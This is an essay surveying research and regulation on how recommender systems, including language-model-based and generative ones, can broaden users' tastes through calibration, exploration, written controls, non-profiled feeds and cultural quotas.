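In *Calibrated Recommendations* (2018), Harald Steck, a researcher at Netflix, proposed that a list of recommendations reflect the proportions of a person's interests. He imagines someone who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films. In film-rating data, the tenth most popular title in a genre was about half as likely to be watched as the most popular one. This viewer chooses romance 2.33 times as often as action, so they are more likely to watch the tenth most popular romance film than the most popular action film. A list of ten that maximizes accuracy therefore contains no action films.

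A calibrated system instead picks the list with the highest value of

(1 − λ) × total score − λ × Σ p(g) ln(p(g)/q(g))

where p(g) is the share of genre g in the person's history and q(g) is its share of the list. The sum measures the mismatch between the two, and here a higher λ gives more weight to calibration. Steck mixes a little of p into q to avoid dividing by zero. For the listener above, the mismatch is 1.13 for three jazz songs, 0.48 for one song from each genre and only 0.0025 for two jazz songs and one metal song. With λ = 0.5, the last of these lists wins.

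A 2025 survey, also called *Calibrated Recommendations*, found that most studies of calibration follow Steck's framework. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* adds theoretical support for calibration by proving that, under certain assumptions about the films' quality, a proportional list is the best one for a viewer who will watch only one film.

Calibration protects a person's minor interests, but it can't by itself introduce new ones. If a listener has played 70 percent jazz, 30 percent metal and no folk, recommending a folk song only increases the mismatch with her history. Steck therefore blends the listener's history with a distribution that covers every genre. If 30 percent of the target is spread evenly over jazz, metal and folk, the target becomes 59 percent jazz, 31 percent metal and 10 percent folk, which leaves room for one folk song in a list of ten.

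### Rewards for later satisfaction

Reinforcement learning can train a system to value what happens after the next click. The system maximizes

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward in the next period, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In the earlier example, a familiar style gave a listener a steady 5 units of enjoyment a month, while an unfamiliar one climbed from 1 to 8. With a monthly γ of 0.9, the unfamiliar style is worth 57 units and the familiar one 50, so the system should introduce it. With a γ of 0.8, the figures are 21 and 25, and it shouldn't.

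Even a system that values later rewards needs evidence of them. If no listener has ever heard the unfamiliar style for eight months, nothing in the log shows that it eventually gives 8 units. Platforms also have to choose something measurable as the reward. Su and colleagues, for example, judge their system by the number of daily users who have interactions that a model predicts they would call satisfying in a survey. That is better than counting clicks, but people may be satisfied with a narrow feed because they are used to it.

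### Teaching the system and widening a taste

Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds both explore an item less as the system becomes sure about it. If a jazz fan skips six arias, she will get less opera, even though in Knight's model she might have enjoyed the twentieth. To give her taste a chance to grow, a system would have to keep playing opera for a while despite the skips.

Random slots don't provide that repetition either. Suppose someone hears 200 songs a month, 5 percent of them chosen at random from a catalogue with 500 equally common styles. Her ten random songs a month would include any particular style about once every four years. If the platform used the same ten slots for a single style, she would hear it ten times in a month, but the platform would learn less about which of the 500 styles she already likes.

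By contrast, a system may learn something from a single exposure. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a Chinese short-video platform that promoted clips of celebrities telling people to go to sleep for a week in 2022. The platform raised the clips' scores between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. for a random group of users, and stopped for each user once a clip had appeared. About 18 percent of this group received a clip, compared with 2 percent of the control group.

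The campaign made people stay up later. Night-time use rose by 14.75 percent that week and was still 3.6 percent higher eight weeks afterwards. Luo and colleagues argue that people's responses revealed an interest in entertainment that the recommender had underestimated. Recommendations did change over the following eight weeks. For example, games made up about 4.07 percent of them instead of 3.92 percent, while books and reading lost share.

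The clips could also have advertised celebrity content, so some of the effect may come from a change in the users. The effect is also surprisingly large. It implies that night-time use nearly doubled among people who saw a clip because of the campaign, so the experiment is worth repeating. If the explanation is right, brief exploration can improve a platform's predictions for weeks without necessarily benefiting users, who in this case lost sleep.

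### Tests of more varied recommendations

*The Effects of Diversity in Algorithmic Recommendations on Digital Content Consumption* (Chen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized experiment on a large music-streaming platform. Users got video recommendations from either the standard algorithm or a version that recommended more diverse content. On average, users who got the more diverse recommendations did not consume more diverse content, and they clicked on videos on slightly fewer days.

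Results were better for active users, who account for most of the platform's use. For every 1 percent increase in the diversity of their recommendations, the diversity of what they consumed rose by 0.55 percent, and they consumed as much as before. Chen and colleagues link this to the system's more accurate predictions of these users' preferences. If that is the reason, accuracy helps a platform broaden consumption, because the system can pick the unfamiliar videos that each person is most likely to watch. But active users may also be more willing to try things, and the experiment didn't randomize prediction accuracy.

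Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023) first interviewed 17 MovieLens users for *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*. Sixteen discussed whether the site had pigeonholed them, and 12 of those felt that it had at some point, but most of those who gave an opinion about this were neutral. Some found a narrow list useful.

The researchers then ran a six-week experiment with 1,859 active users and followed them for another three months. They sorted all the site's films into 24 clusters by content. One group got a row of broad recommendations, which opened into pages with one film from every cluster. A second group could also adjust the breadth with a slider. The control group got no new features, but the researchers sent them a message saying that their recommendations might change, so that the announcement alone wouldn't create a difference between the groups.

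During the experiment, people whose past ratings covered a narrow range of films logged in 8.3 times a month with the slider and 7.0 times with the row alone, compared with 5.7 times in the control group. Some of this difference remained afterward. But the films they rated were not clearly more varied than the control group's.

People who already had varied tastes seemed to benefit less. Those with the slider saved 0.69 films per visit to watch later, compared with 1.03 for those in the control group. Perhaps they were already finding enough variety, and the broad list replaced films that suited them better. These results are tentative because Sun and colleagues compared eight outcomes across several groups and two periods, so a few differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

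Both experiments suggest that showing people more variety often doesn't make what they consume more varied. More active users benefited in one experiment, and people with narrower histories benefited in the other. These results don't strictly conflict, because the two groups can overlap and the studies measured different benefits.

### The benefits to other viewers

An ordinary experiment can make exploration look worse than it is. Suppose one group of users sees many untested videos, and a few turn out to be excellent. The recommender learns this and shows the excellent ones to the control group as well. Both groups benefit, but only the first had to see the weaker videos, so comparing the groups shows only the harm from exploration.

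Su and colleagues solved this problem by splitting the videos as well as the users. For example, 5 percent of users might explore 5 percent of the videos, while the control group had a different 5 percent of the videos. The exploring group's feed had slots reserved for new and little-watched videos. A video lost access to those slots once it had received a set number of positive responses, and the researchers counted only the responses it got afterwards.

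Over three months, about 50 percent more videos became successful in the exploring group. The increase was similar for videos with at least 10,000 positive responses and those with at least 10 million, so exploration found future hits as well as niche videos. Creators in that group also later made more videos that attracted an audience.

To test whether viewers benefit from a larger supply of successful videos, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and it fell further when more videos were hidden and as time went on. This supports the idea that exploration has long-term benefits, but only indirectly, because hiding videos that people would have watched may not have the opposite effect to adding videos they have never seen.

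They also tested Thompson sampling for six weeks in an ordinary experiment. The number of satisfied daily users rose steadily, and people responded positively to 1.25 percent more topics. Here, exploration did not visibly reduce satisfaction in the short term, and each person's range of interests seems to have widened slightly.

The early viewers of a new video take the risk that it's bad, and later viewers benefit if it's good. Established creators can also lose exposure. In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues describe a one-week test in which a video platform stopped recommending some very popular creators, less than 0.05 percent of all creators, to a tenth of its users. Those users spent 1.34 percent less time watching videos, but uploaded 2.71 percent more of their own.

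Zeng and colleagues think seeing less popular creators made people feel they could compete. People may also have made videos in some of the time they would otherwise have spent watching. Either way, viewers got a little less entertainment and the hidden creators lost some of their audience, while the platform gained new videos. Those videos were no more popular than the users' uploads would otherwise have been, so it isn't clear that the extra supply made up for the lost viewing.

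### Language models as explorers

Recent industrial systems use language models to propose new interests. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) explains why this might help. Older exploration models learn from the moves between interests recorded in a platform's log, so they remain part of the feedback loop. If the platform has hardly ever shown opera to jazz fans, the log contains few moves from jazz to opera, but a language model can connect the two using its general training. The paper reports that its system gave more novel and better recommendations than existing models in live tests. *Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM* (2025), which used a model that handles video as well as text, also found gains in novelty, diversity and measures of satisfaction.

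*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about another Google system. A language model summarizes the groups of videos a person has watched and suggests three new interests related to each group. For each request, the system picks one existing interest and one new interest at random, then searches for matching videos. In a test lasting more than 30 days, watch time and the number of topics people engaged with each rose by 0.04 percent, and the number of people with several lasting topics rose by 0.03 percent.

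These effects are tiny for any one person, though the platform has billions of users. Videos from the new interests also appeared 41 percent less often than videos from existing interests, but people were 13.6 percent more likely to watch them when they did appear. Wang and colleagues conclude that the later ranking stage has trouble surfacing novel content. But if the ranking stage sets a higher bar for new interests, only the most promising of those videos get through, which would explain their high watch rate. The platform could test whether people would also watch the others by exempting a random sample of them from the ranking.

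Casual users accounted for most of the gain in watch time, whereas in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, active users gained most. This may be because a language model needs less history to make a reasonable guess about someone, but that explanation is speculative, since watch time and variety are different outcomes.

In *NEXT* (2026), a platform with about 100 million users added suggestions from a model that reasons about video content. Watch time rose by 0.53 percent and the number of distinct videos people saw rose by 0.51 percent. These increases are so close that, here too, people could have seen more videos simply because they watched for longer.

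*When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* proposes exploring what the person is curious about rather than what the system is unsure about. Its measure scores an unfamiliar item higher if the person already knows something related to it, so the approach is better than random slots for building on existing taste. In a month-long test with 516,201 users of an Asian video platform, it raised the share of recommendations that people clicked by 2.75 percentage points.

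The benefit varied by age. The effect on clicks was 13.84 points lower for people over 60 than for people who hadn't given their age, and it was higher for every younger group. Since the average effect was 2.75 points, clicks among the over-60s must have fallen. It would be better for the platform to set the weight on curiosity by each person's responses than to lower it for everyone over 60, because some 70-year-olds are keener to explore than much younger people.

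Most of these tests took place on video feeds, where a poor recommendation wastes a few seconds. A poor film or novel recommendation could waste much more time.

### Generating outside the profile

A generator could use the same methods, but other users would benefit less. When Google's exploration finds a good video, millions of other people can watch it. If a generator makes an experimental song for one listener and she loves it, nobody else benefits unless the platform shares the song or uses her response to make better songs for others.

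The most direct approach would be to ignore part of the profile now and then. A music generator could replace a listener's usual style with another, or use Thompson sampling over features such as tempo and instruments. A language model could also suggest a new interest to use as a prompt. Wang and colleagues tested the suggestion step, but their system used the suggestions to find existing videos. For songs or films made for one person, generating outside the profile is still a proposal.

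The nearest live example is a system that writes search suggestions for shoppers on Taobao's home page. Xu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *AIGQ*, train it with one reward for each suggestion's relevance and another for the list as a whole, including its diversity. They report that it improved business measures and user engagement in live tests. But the training data for the version meant to cover more interests excludes suggestions that fit poorly with a person's past behaviour. So the system can cover more of someone's interests while rarely suggesting anything outside them. Its suggestions also lead only to existing products.

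A designer would have to check that the items outside each listener's profile differ between listeners, because a generator with a style of its own could give everyone something new while making them more alike. Methods for making a model's output more varied would help.

### Sequences from the familiar to the unfamiliar

A generator could also put the bridges between styles, described earlier, in a planned order. For a jazz fan, it might make several songs that are a quarter opera, then several that are half, then several that are three quarters, moving on when she finishes most of the songs at one stage. This would provide the repeated exposure that a random slot lacks. Nobody seems to have tested this approach with generated music.

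The indirect evidence is mixed. Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, built a feed that changes gradually because sudden changes had disoriented someone in an earlier study. After a person chooses a new direction, the feed replaces 20 to 30 percent of its items at each refresh. In a lab study with 28 people, people explored an average of 7.4 categories with the feed and 4.1 with a chatbot they had to start themselves. But unlike the chatbot, the feed also offered suggestions to click, so the gradual mixing may not have been what helped.

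*Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), a study of TikTok, found that secretly removing a few videos from a recommended sequence quickly made the experience worse, so the order of a feed seems to matter. It also found that people like changes of topic, which suggests that a sequence shouldn't stay on one connecting topic for too long.

But in Liang and Willemsen's experiment, people moved further towards a new genre when they started with typical songs than with songs close to their taste. Those people had chosen the genre, so they may not have needed a gentle introduction. A good test would randomly assign listeners to the gradual sequence, an equal number of typical opera recordings, or their usual music, then measure several months later how much they liked unfamiliar opera.

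### Reserved space for human and shared works

A platform could reserve part of each person's feed for works made by people, or for works that many other users are also shown. Google's experiment shows that reserved slots can help existing videos find an audience, but it didn't test whether such slots protect variety in a feed otherwise full of generated items.

Giving human-made songs a share of slots does not guarantee them the same share of listening. Suppose one song in five is human-made, and a listener immediately skips half of those but finishes every generated song. Human-made songs make up only 11 percent of the songs she finishes. If the platform wants a higher share of listening to go to human-made songs, it has to choose ones that listeners will finish, which again requires good predictions. It may also have to accept some lost plays.

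The choice of works also depends on the aim. Giving everyone the same twenty songs gives people something to talk about but makes their listening more alike. Giving each person different works made by humans makes their listening more varied but leaves them less to talk about together. Recommendations from friends could provide some of both benefits. In an experiment on the Chinese app WeChat with more than 2.1 million users, Huang, Ji and Lin (2025), in *Algorithms vs. Peers*, found that sharing by friends exposed people to more novel content, while algorithms got people to engage with it more. A platform might therefore let friends supply candidates and an algorithm choose among them, though this combination is also a proposal.

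### Limits on what a profile learns from

When a system generates most of what someone hears, it also produces most of the evidence about their taste. Suppose a listener's own choices are half jazz and half metal, but a generator supplies 90 percent of her plays, and 90 percent of its songs are jazz. A profile that counts every play equally would be 86 percent jazz. Capping generated plays at 20 percent of the profile would lower that to 58 percent.

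The drawback is slower learning. A strict limit would also work badly for people who rarely choose anything, because the system would have little other evidence about them. And it would discard what the system learns from exploration, such as a user's unexpected enthusiasm for opera.

A better rule might resemble the correction that Chaney and colleagues simulated for recommenders, with full weight for responses to items the system picked at random and less weight for responses to items it already expected the person to like. The random items are a fairer test of taste because the profile didn't influence which ones appeared. A live test for generated items would be new, and could compare how far each listener's profile drifts from the music she chooses when the generator is off, with and without the rule.

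## What can users and regulators do to keep choices broad?

A platform decides how much its recommender explores, but users can tell the platform what they want, and governments can require it to offer a different kind of feed or carry certain works. These measures make platforms more responsive and give people more options, but there is much less evidence that they broaden what people consume.

### Writing to a recommender

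In September 2026, Spotify began letting adult Premium subscribers in the United States read a short description of their taste and type what they want more or less of. According to Hypebot's *Spotify Now Lets Listeners Tell Its Algorithm What They Want* (2026), the company tested the feature in New Zealand first, and changes usually reach a subscriber's home page within a few hours.

*Textual User Taste* (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, 2026) describes how Spotify makes these profiles. A language model receives a summary of what a person plays, follows and hides, and any note they have written. It writes a profile with separate parts for music, podcasts, audiobooks and listening habits. Spotify can turn the profile into an embedding and compare it with songs, so a note that moves the embedding towards jazz raises the scores of jazz songs.

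To test this, the researchers added requests such as "more jazz" to people's profiles and recalculated the embeddings. Across eight genres and moods, the share of the top 20 recommendations that matched the request rose from 56 to 74 percent. Requests for music to suit a situation, such as falling asleep, shifted recommendations even more.

Requests to avoid something, such as "no electronic music", moved recommendations towards it, because the embedding mostly encodes the topic of the text and largely loses the "no". A platform can add a separate filter for dislikes or train its model on them. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) takes the second approach, with profiles that state a person's dislikes as well as their likes.

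It is also unclear how well the profiles keep up when taste changes. When Fazelnia and colleagues regenerated profiles after three and seven days, the new ones were very similar to the old, but about 95 percent of the listening data behind them was also unchanged. They also didn't test whether listeners were happier with the steered recommendations.

Facebook introduced a similar tool in October 2026. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that people can add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt. The prompts apply to both the main feed and short videos, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization* (2026).

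*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta uses on Facebook and Instagram to act on interests people declare. If someone adds "painting", the system searches for painting videos, raises their scores and reserves a few of the top positions for them. It also counts how many the person has seen recently, so that one request doesn't take over the feed.

In a randomized test on Instagram, switching off all these steps lowered the chance that a new interest would bring a matching video the same day by 33.5 percentage points. The search for extra videos accounted for 13.7 points, the reserved positions for 11.1 and the higher scores for 8.7. A control that only reorders the videos a recommender has already found would therefore do much less than all these steps together.

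### Are written wishes broader than clicks?

A user's written request can make a feed broader or narrower. Suppose a listener's feed is 70 percent metal and 30 percent folk, which gives an effective number of genres of 1.8. If she asks for jazz, and it replaces a fifth of both genres, the number rises to 2.7. If she asks for more metal, and the feed shifts to 76 percent metal and 24 percent folk, the number falls to 1.7.

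What users say they want seems to contain information that their clicks don't. Guo and colleagues found that people liked 11.55 percent of the videos that matched an interest they had declared, compared with 9.90 percent of their other recommendations. But they spent 10 percent less time on each matching video and skipped more of them within three seconds, so a recommender that maximized viewing time might cut back on the videos people had asked for. When people rejected an interest that Meta had inferred, 41 percent of the time it was because they had watched such videos without being personally interested in them.

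These figures compare different videos rather than randomly assigned groups, so the gap in likes may have other causes. What a person wishes to see can also differ from what they click on without covering a broader range.

Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) measured variety directly in *Compass*, a study of a browser extension they built for YouTube Shorts. Eight people used it for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. The extension prompted them about their preferences as they scrolled. When too few matching videos appeared, it played and liked some in a background tab to influence YouTube's algorithm, and if that didn't work, it inserted videos directly into the feed. Seven other people could also write preferences, but they had to open a separate page and start the process themselves.

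Videos that matched people's wishes made up 49.3 percent of the feed with Compass and 20.3 percent in the comparison group. Compass inserts matching videos, which accounts for some of this difference. Variety, measured by the Vendi score, did not differ significantly between the groups, though a study of 15 people could easily miss a fairly large difference.

One participant, whose feed was full of classic rock and guitars, asked for videos about producing electronic music and began to get them. But participants mostly asked for particular topics, such as the history of the Beatles, and rarely for more variety.

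*Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test at Meta. Over several months, adults in the United States and Canada could tap feedback options that a language model had written for each post, and the system used their choices to adjust their feeds. They dismissed 1.70 percent fewer posts than the control group, and a measure of lasting engagement with new interests rose by 0.16 percent. When Meta showed the options without adjusting the feed, neither measure improved. People couldn't type their own requests in this test, and free text might do more, but the evidence so far is stronger that such controls match feeds to people's preferences than that they broaden what people consume.

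People may need a way to ask for unfamiliar material. In *Tasteply*, Choi and Lee (2026) gave five researchers a map of their own interests that they could move around in to change a social media feed. When browsing without a goal, participants cared more about how much unfamiliar material appeared than about which posts did. Negroponte imagined a similar knob in 1995. On MovieLens, though, people given a slider for breadth did not clearly go on to rate more varied films.

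### Who uses the controls

Controls can't do much for people who don't use them. In the Compass study, the seven people with a separate settings page refined their preferences only once in total, and one forgot that the page existed. Those who saw prompts in the feed made an average of 11.5 refinements each. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that few people volunteer feedback, so passive users mostly get the ordinary ranking.

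Public figures on how many people use feed controls are scarce. The closest comparison is with safety tools for teenagers, such as break reminders and screen-time limits. KGI's *Measuring Risk* (2026), using internal Meta and TikTok data that emerged in American lawsuits, reports that often fewer than 2 percent of minors used these tools. This is only a rough guide, because teenagers may have more reason to avoid a screen-time limit than adults have to avoid a music setting.

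If 2 percent of users adopt a control that makes their consumption 20 percent more varied, average variety across all users rises by 0.4 percent. A default that makes everyone's consumption 1 percent more varied would achieve more than twice as much. This is a good reason to put controls in the feed and to pay attention to defaults.

A platform could test whether writing requests widens users' consumption by inviting a random half of them to write one. It should then compare everyone in the two halves, including people who ignored the invitation, because those who accept are probably more curious to begin with.

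### A feed without profiling

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling. This requirement also covers recommended adverts, according to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal analysis. The duty applies to services that the European Commission has designated because about 10 percent of the EU's population uses them each month. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), these include services from Meta, Google and TikTok, and the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026. Netflix isn't covered because it selects its own catalogue and doesn't host user uploads.

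The Act doesn't require the alternative to be varied. CheckFirst's *Understanding Your New Rights Under the EU’s Digital Services Act* found that Instagram and Facebook offered chronological feeds, while TikTok offered popular videos. A chronological feed can be very narrow if the accounts a person follows are similar, such as twenty jazz clubs. Popular videos could make each person's viewing more varied while making different people's viewing more alike, as the lists of hits did for listening in Spotify's podcast experiment.

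Platforms can also make the option hard to use. In April 2025 Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil rights group, and other organizations complained to Ireland's media regulator about Meta's version. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court the same year, arguing, according to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026), that the option was hard to find and that the apps returned people to the profiled feed whenever they started a new session.

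In October 2025 the court found that Meta had broken the Act. Since January 1, 2026, Dutch users have been able to switch to a feed without profiling and keep it, according to Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders*. DSA Observatory's *Investigation* found limited access to such feeds on TikTok and Snapchat as well as Facebook.

The Dutch ruling also made it possible to measure its effects. Researchers with access to Meta's data could count how many Dutch users switched and how many were still using the new feed six months later. They could also compare changes in what Dutch users watched with changes among Dutch-speaking Belgians, if the lasting switch wasn't available in Belgium. That comparison would be better evidence than comparing people who switched with people who didn't.

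Regulators have also begun to look at default feeds. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the EU told TikTok to change its For You feed because of a "rabbit hole effect". An order of this kind could affect far more people than an optional setting. But it is meant to reduce harm, and a feed can become less harmful without offering a wider range of music or film.

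### Off switches and quotas

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, also require providers to offer either recommendations that don't target personal characteristics or an easy way to switch recommendations off. People can choose or delete the tags a service uses to describe them. The rules also encourage providers to remove repetitive content and break up runs of similar items, which addresses variety more directly than the European option does.

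Cultural quotas affect the supply of works. The EU requires video-on-demand services to fill at least 30 percent of their catalogues with European works and to give those works prominence. Canada's Online Streaming Act of 2023 lets the broadcasting regulator set conditions that make Canadian programmes easier to find, but does not let it require a specific algorithm.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it reach items made for one person? |
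|---|---|---|
| EU option without profiling | Designated platforms and search engines | Unclear |
| China's opt-out | Services using recommendation algorithms in mainland China | Probably, because the rules' definition includes algorithms that generate content |
| EU share of European works | Video-on-demand services, with exemptions for small ones | Probably not, because the service has no such item in its catalogue |
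| Canada's discoverability conditions | Online broadcasting services under the regulator's authority | Depends on what the regulator accepts as a Canadian programme |

The European answer is unclear because of how the Act defines a recommender system. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) quotes the definition, which covers automated systems that a platform uses to "suggest" or "prioritise" specific information. An AI-made video posted to TikTok is covered like any other video there. A song that a system composes for one listener is a harder case, since the system isn't choosing between existing songs. ChatGPT's designation as a search engine shows that the Act can apply to a service that generates answers, but it doesn't settle this question.

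Even if the duty applied, people who wrote no prompt would all get the generator's default style, which could make what they hear more alike.

Quotas have a different weakness because they set a share of the catalogue, not a share of what viewers see or watch. A service could stock 300 European films among 1,000 but recommend them so rarely that viewers hardly notice them. The European and Canadian rules therefore cover prominence as well, but prominence is harder to define. For example, a service could give European films their own row but put it at the bottom of the home page, where it would do little good.

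Quotas are also based on where works come from or what language they are in, rather than how varied they are. French radio stations have to play a minimum share of songs in French, and some met the quota by repeating a few hits. In 2016, France changed the law so that if a station's ten most-played French songs make up more than half of its French-language plays, the excess no longer counts toward the quota. A streaming service could similarly meet a local quota by recommending one local star to everybody.

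### What outsiders can check

A catalogue quota is the easiest of these rules to check, because a regulator can count titles. Anyone with an account can test whether a feed setting lasts, though it takes time. In *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), Bits of Freedom describes using Meta's apps more than ever for several months to find out whether the company was following the court's orders.

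Checking what a setting does inside the recommender is much harder, and a user has little chance of doing it when even paid auditors have failed. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines audits required by the Digital Services Act, including the accounting firm KPMG's audit of TikTok. KPMG could not get enough evidence to determine whether choosing an option had changed the recommendations properly throughout the audit period.

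Outsiders can't tell by testing a setting whether it broadened people's choices, because that depends on what people go on to play. A regulator could ask a platform to keep a small random group of users on a different default and publish how varied choices are in both groups, per person and overall, using a method agreed in advance. Netflix already runs comparisons like this for its own purposes, so the extra cost should be modest.

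Written controls also take fairly little computing time. In *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, creating or editing a profile takes 10 to 13 seconds, and using it takes about a fiftieth of a second. A feed without profiling is easy to build but may be less engaging, as the list of popular titles was in the Netflix simulation. If few people switch to it, the platform loses little, but any benefit is also small. Quotas can cost services more, because they may have to license or commission works they would not otherwise have bought.

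### Shared as well as varied

Public broadcasters have long tried to serve minority interests while giving a whole country something in common. They also have some freedom to lead taste. In the late 1990s the BBC's pop station, Radio 1, refocused on new music and took risks on unfamiliar genres, which was harder for commercial stations that had to maximize their audience.

A personalized service can pursue the same aims, but ordinary diversity scores don't measure them. In 2022 Andres Ferraro and colleagues proposed a metric called commonality. Editors first pick a category they think everyone should encounter, such as films by women or folk music from a minority community. For each user, the metric estimates the chance that the recommendations will make that person familiar with the category. It then multiplies the chances for all users.

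Suppose one recommender gives Ana a 90 percent chance of becoming familiar with folk and Ben a 10 percent chance, while another gives each of them 50 percent. The average is the same, but commonality is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the second. A system scores lower if it leaves some people out, even if it gives others a great deal. High commonality doesn't require everyone to hear the same songs, so each person can still hear varied music.

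For the same reason, a high score doesn't guarantee a shared experience. Ana and Ben may become familiar with folk through different songs, and a generator could raise commonality by making each of them folk songs that nobody else will ever hear. Even if they hear the same song, neither may know that the other has heard it. A service designed to get people talking about music would have to choose specific works and tell listeners that others were hearing them too, as a radio presenter does automatically. The score also doesn't measure whether anybody came to like folk.

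Somebody has to choose the categories, and reasonable editors will disagree. Public broadcasters at least have procedures for complaints and outside scrutiny. A private platform could publish its editors' choices and reasons, and consult people who know a genre well, but the rules above don't require either.

### Is it paternalistic to steer taste?

Many people will object that adults can decide for themselves what to enjoy, and that a platform or a ministry shouldn't try to improve their taste. The usual reply is that every default influences what people choose. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made this argument in *Nudge* (2008) with the example of a cafeteria. People tend to take the food that comes first, and a cafeteria has to put some food first, just as a home page has to put something at the top.

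This reply works well against the idea that a recommender won't affect people's taste if it is left alone. A feed that maximizes viewing time already reflects a company's decision about what matters, and in Meta's data, people don't always seem to spend the most time on the videos they asked for. A recommender has to put something first, but the reply doesn't justify steering taste in any particular direction.

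The objection to steering people's choices is strongest when a system overrides a clear and informed wish. Someone who has tried many kinds of music and asks for only Baroque should get it. The objection is also strong when people can't see the steering or turn it off, and when a government picks the works, because officials may favour art that flatters them. It is much weaker when one song in twenty is unfamiliar and the listener can skip it in a second.

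Some of these measures are meant to help other people rather than improve the listener. France's radio quota supports people who write and sing in French, and exploration on a video platform helps later viewers find good new videos. Listeners and viewers give up a little for the sake of others, as taxpayers do when they fund public libraries. The charge of paternalism therefore doesn't apply, and it is better to ask whether the benefits to others are worth what listeners and viewers give up.

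Written requests could also resolve part of the dispute. If the jazz fan who keeps skipping arias has written that she would like to get into opera, playing her more of it is what she asked for, as long as she can easily change her mind. Playing her more would be presumptuous if she had never shown any interest in opera.
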